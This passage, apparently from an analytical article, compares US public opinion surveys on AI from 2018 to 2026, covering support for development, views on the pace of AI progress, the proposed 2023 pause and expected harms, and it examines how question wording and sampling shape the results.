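A daily survey that began in April 2024 uses a different question. People choose one of seven answers, scored from −3 to +3, to say how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence." A program picks participants at random from about 90,000 eligible members of Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. The average score was 0.99 over the first 30 days and 0.46 over the 30 days to May 31, 2026.

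Jones fitted two straight lines to the daily averages and let the data determine where they met. In the best fit, support rose by 0.41 points a year until April 18, 2025, give or take about five weeks, and then fell by 0.98 points a year. Working backward from May 2026 at that rate puts the peak at about 1.5. An earlier version of the paper, *Americans' Support for AI Development*, reported that support was increasing. It covered the first 4,067 respondents, or about a year of data, which ended almost exactly at the peak.

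Jones gives the first month's average a 95% range of 0.94 to 1.03, which looks too narrow. His comparison of men and women implies that individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1.6. With that spread and roughly 330 respondents in 30 days, the margin of error should be about ±0.18. The drop from 0.99 to 0.46 is still twice its margin of error of ±0.25, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

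A survey from October 2025 asked about research instead of development. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, report that 61% of 2,519 adults agreed that they supported research involving AI, while about 20% disagreed and 19% did neither. Net support was therefore about 42 points, more than twice the 2018 figure. Respondents first read a description of AI that was less comforting than the 2018 preamble, since it mentioned military and police uses and said that AI can replace humans for many tasks. But research, which Morning Consult's 2017 poll also asked about, is a milder thing to support than development. Net support among the same respondents was only 14 points for federal funding of AI research, with 47% agreeing and 32% disagreeing.

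Dividing each survey's average by its highest possible score puts the results on a common scale from −1 (everyone strongly opposed) to +1 (everyone strongly in favor). The 2018 result is 0.25 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.13, and the May 2026 result is 0.46 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.15.

| Date | What respondents rated | Sample | Common scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Support or opposition, 5 points | 2,000 people from YouGov's panel | 0.13 |
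| April 2022 | Support or opposition, 7 points | One weekly survey | 0.16 |
| Spring 2024 | Agreement with "further development", 7 points | About 330 Prolific members | 0.33 |
| October 2025 | Agreement with supporting research, 7 points | 2,519 people from an online panel | 0.22 |
| May 2026 | Agreement with "further development", 7 points | About 330 Prolific members | 0.15 |

The scores in this table are hard to compare because the surveys differed in their questions and respondents. Support appears to double between 2022 and 2024, after ChatGPT came out, and then return to its 2018 level, but the apparent doubling coincides with Jones's switch to a new question. The newer format also favors agreement, which probably raises the score. The number of answer options affects the score too. If everyone chose the mildest supportive answer, the 2018 survey would score 0.5 and Jones's would score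 0.33, though opinion would be the same. The 2018 respondents also read a preamble, while Jones describes none, and people who do studies on Prolific may be unusually comfortable with technology.

Two surveys from October 2025 give a rough idea of how much such differences matter. Jones's fitted line puts his measure at about 0.34 that month, compared with 0.22 for Eom and colleagues. That gap of 0.12 is four times the largest difference among the 2018, 2022 and 2026 figures, so support in 2026 could be well above or well below its 2018 level. The safest comparison is within the daily survey, which kept the same question and source of respondents. Support in that survey clearly fell after early 2025.

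Jones predicted that the average would reach +0.01 in December 2026 and turn negative in 2027. The data in his paper end in May, too early to confirm this. If the average kept falling by 0.98 points a year, it would drop from 0.46 in mid-May to about −0.1 by mid-December, so he expected the decline to slow slightly. He plans to keep the survey running until at least June 2027 and posts the results on a public dashboard.

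### Whether AI is moving too fast

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for regulation to prevent AI catastrophes, had YouGov survey 1,001 American voters in July 2023. According to the institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, 72% wanted to slow down the development of AI and 8% wanted to speed it up.

These two numbers seem to come from different questions, both quoted in AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until January 2024). In one, 72% chose "We should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence" and 12% chose "We should more quickly develop and deploy artificial intelligence." In the other, which followed brief arguments, 82% chose "We should go slowly and deliberately" and 8% chose "We should speed up development." By November 2026 the AI Policy Institute's website showed the second pair,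 82% and 8%, but other writers had already repeated the mixed pair.

The institute says openly in its 2023 release that it wants to "pressure lawmakers to take action" and to fill the need for an organization that will "both gauge and shape public opinion." AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) calls it a "pro-caution advocacy organization." Readers may reasonably suspect such a group of writing questions that produce the answers it wants, and some of its questions do lean that way. In a June 2026 poll, published in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), it asked 1,007 likely voters to agree or disagree with a statement that there is "a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should address it. 84% agreed, but respondents could not accept one half of the statement and reject the other.

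Other questions in the same poll were more balanced, giving the case for and against a policy before asking for an opinion. Pollsters with no obvious stake in slowing AI also get lopsided results when they offer only two choices. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) describes an Axios Harris poll in which 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, and 23% preferred a rapid advance. In an undated Fox News poll, about eight in ten voters favored a careful approach and two in ten favored moving rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. The cautious options in these polls are hard to reject, like the 2018 statement about careful management.

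Questions that let people say the pace of AI development is fine give a better idea of how many want it to change. In September 2026, AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel about the pace in the United States. Labow reports that 64% thought it was too fast and 8% too slow, with a margin of error of ±2.9 percentage points. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 27% thought it was about right. The table orders this poll and five earlier questions by how many people took neither side.

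| Poll | Date | Slower, or too fast | Faster, or too slow | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | March 2023 | 33% | 11% | 56% |
| AIMS | 2023 | 49% | 2.5% | 48.5% |
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | 64% | 8% | 28% |
| AI Policy Institute, first question | July 2023 | 72% | 12% | 16% |
| AI Policy Institute, after arguments | July 2023 | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| Axios Harris | 2025 | 77% | 23% | 0% |

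The Public First figures come from AI Impacts, and the figures for AIMS, an AI survey run by the research organization Sentience Institute, come from *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. In 2023 alone, the share who wanted AI to go slower ranged from 33% to 82%. The low figure comes from a poll that also let people choose to continue development at about the same pace, and 39% did. So the institute's questions very likely exaggerated how many voters actively wanted a slowdown. But they did not create the imbalance, because people who wanted AI to go slower outnumbered those who wanted it faster by at least three to one in every row.

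Differences in answer options also make it hard to tell whether more people now think AI is moving too fast. In 2026, 64% of AP-NORC's respondents thought so, compared with 49% in the 2023 AIMS survey. But 19% of the AIMS respondents were uncertain, an answer that almost nobody gave AP-NORC. Excluding them raises the AIMS figure to 60%. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports another poll from September 2026, in which only half of voters thought AI was moving too fast.

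None of this contradicts support for development, since people can want a technology and still want it developed carefully. If the 61% who supported AI research in October 2025 and the 64% who found the pace too fast in September 2026 reflect stable opinions, at least 25% of adults held both views. In the Public First poll, 24% thought banning new AI research was a good idea and 48% thought it was a bad one, even though more people wanted AI to slow down than to speed up. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Americans likewise wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it.

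In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, support for a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's depended on whether respondents were offered a middle position. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the safety measures. The institute writes in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that the size of the majority for oversight "depends on the question."

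People who think AI is moving too fast don't necessarily support any particular remedy. They might oppose a government-imposed slowdown, for example, because they fear that China would not slow down too.

### The proposed pause of 2023

After more than 1,000 technology leaders and others signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, YouGov asked over 20,000 people about the pause in April 2023. Respondents first read a message in favor of the pause, and 69% supported it while 13% opposed it. In follow-up polls with other wordings, YouGov found support of 58% to 61%.

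Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, asked a more neutral version of the question that same month. It told 2,444 adults that some technology leaders had called for a pause and that others disagreed, and estimated support at 51% and opposition at 25%, with 20% neutral and 4% unsure. Rethink Priorities suggests the neutral framing may explain the lower support. But one of YouGov's versions also included a statement against the pause, and 60% still supported it, so the option to answer "neutral" may have mattered more. In July the AI Policy Institute asked about a pause enforced by law, and 49% supported it, the lowest figure of the group, even though the institute has a reputation for inflating support for caution.

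These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They measure how people reacted, when AI was much less capable, to a particular letter calling for a six-month pause.

### Worry and expected harm

Questions about feelings resemble the support question even less, but they have the best long-running series. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of all adults more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since, and was 52% among the 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026. From 2021 to 2026, the share more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 9%.

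The answer choices have been the same in every survey. Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) shows that the two one-sided choices appeared in random order and the balanced one always came last. The first survey, in 2021, referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", which may have sounded less alarming than "artificial intelligence", but this can't explain the jump between 2022 and 2023.

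Concern in Pew's surveys hardly changed between 2024 and 2026, while support in Jones's rose and then fell sharply. One possible reason is that Pew's question measures only whether concern or excitement is stronger. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2025 and is now deeply alarmed would give the same answer both times.

Another probability-based survey does show a reversal. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who thought AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. This makes it less likely that the reversal in Jones's data was unique to Prolific. But Gallup's surveys are a year apart, so they can't confirm his date of April 2025.

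Small differences in these questions can reverse the result. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm and 41% expected more harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities asked a similar question and found that 48% expected more good and 31% expected more harm. Opinion can hardly have changed that much in that time. Monmouth described AI as computers that "can think for themselves", which may have brought frightening machines to mind. Rethink Priorities also offered more degrees of good and harm to choose from, so fewer people chose the middle answer, and it used a different kind of sample.

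People can also want to slow AI down without expecting it to harm society. In YouGov's June 2023 poll, 29% of respondents expected AI to have positive effects on society, 35% expected negative effects and 25% expected neither, but 56% supported a six-month pause. At least 21% of respondents therefore supported a pause without expecting AI to harm society overall, perhaps as a precaution.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026), published on Our World in Data, compares five recent surveys and finds that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them. It includes only surveys that select people at random, which rules out the 2018 survey, Jones's and the AI Policy Institute's. The margin was widest in Pew's survey, at 52% to 9%. Quinnipiac University, which offered no middle answer as prominent as Pew's, found that 55% expected more harm than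 good and 34% expected more good than harm. In an October 2026 Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good."

The article's title overstates the findings, because the comparison covers feelings and expected effects but not support for development. Eom and colleagues asked about both. Of their respondents, 49% chose one of the two highest ratings for AI's risk to society, and only 26% did so for its benefits. But 61% of all respondents supported AI research, so at least a tenth of the sample supported the research while rating the risk that high.
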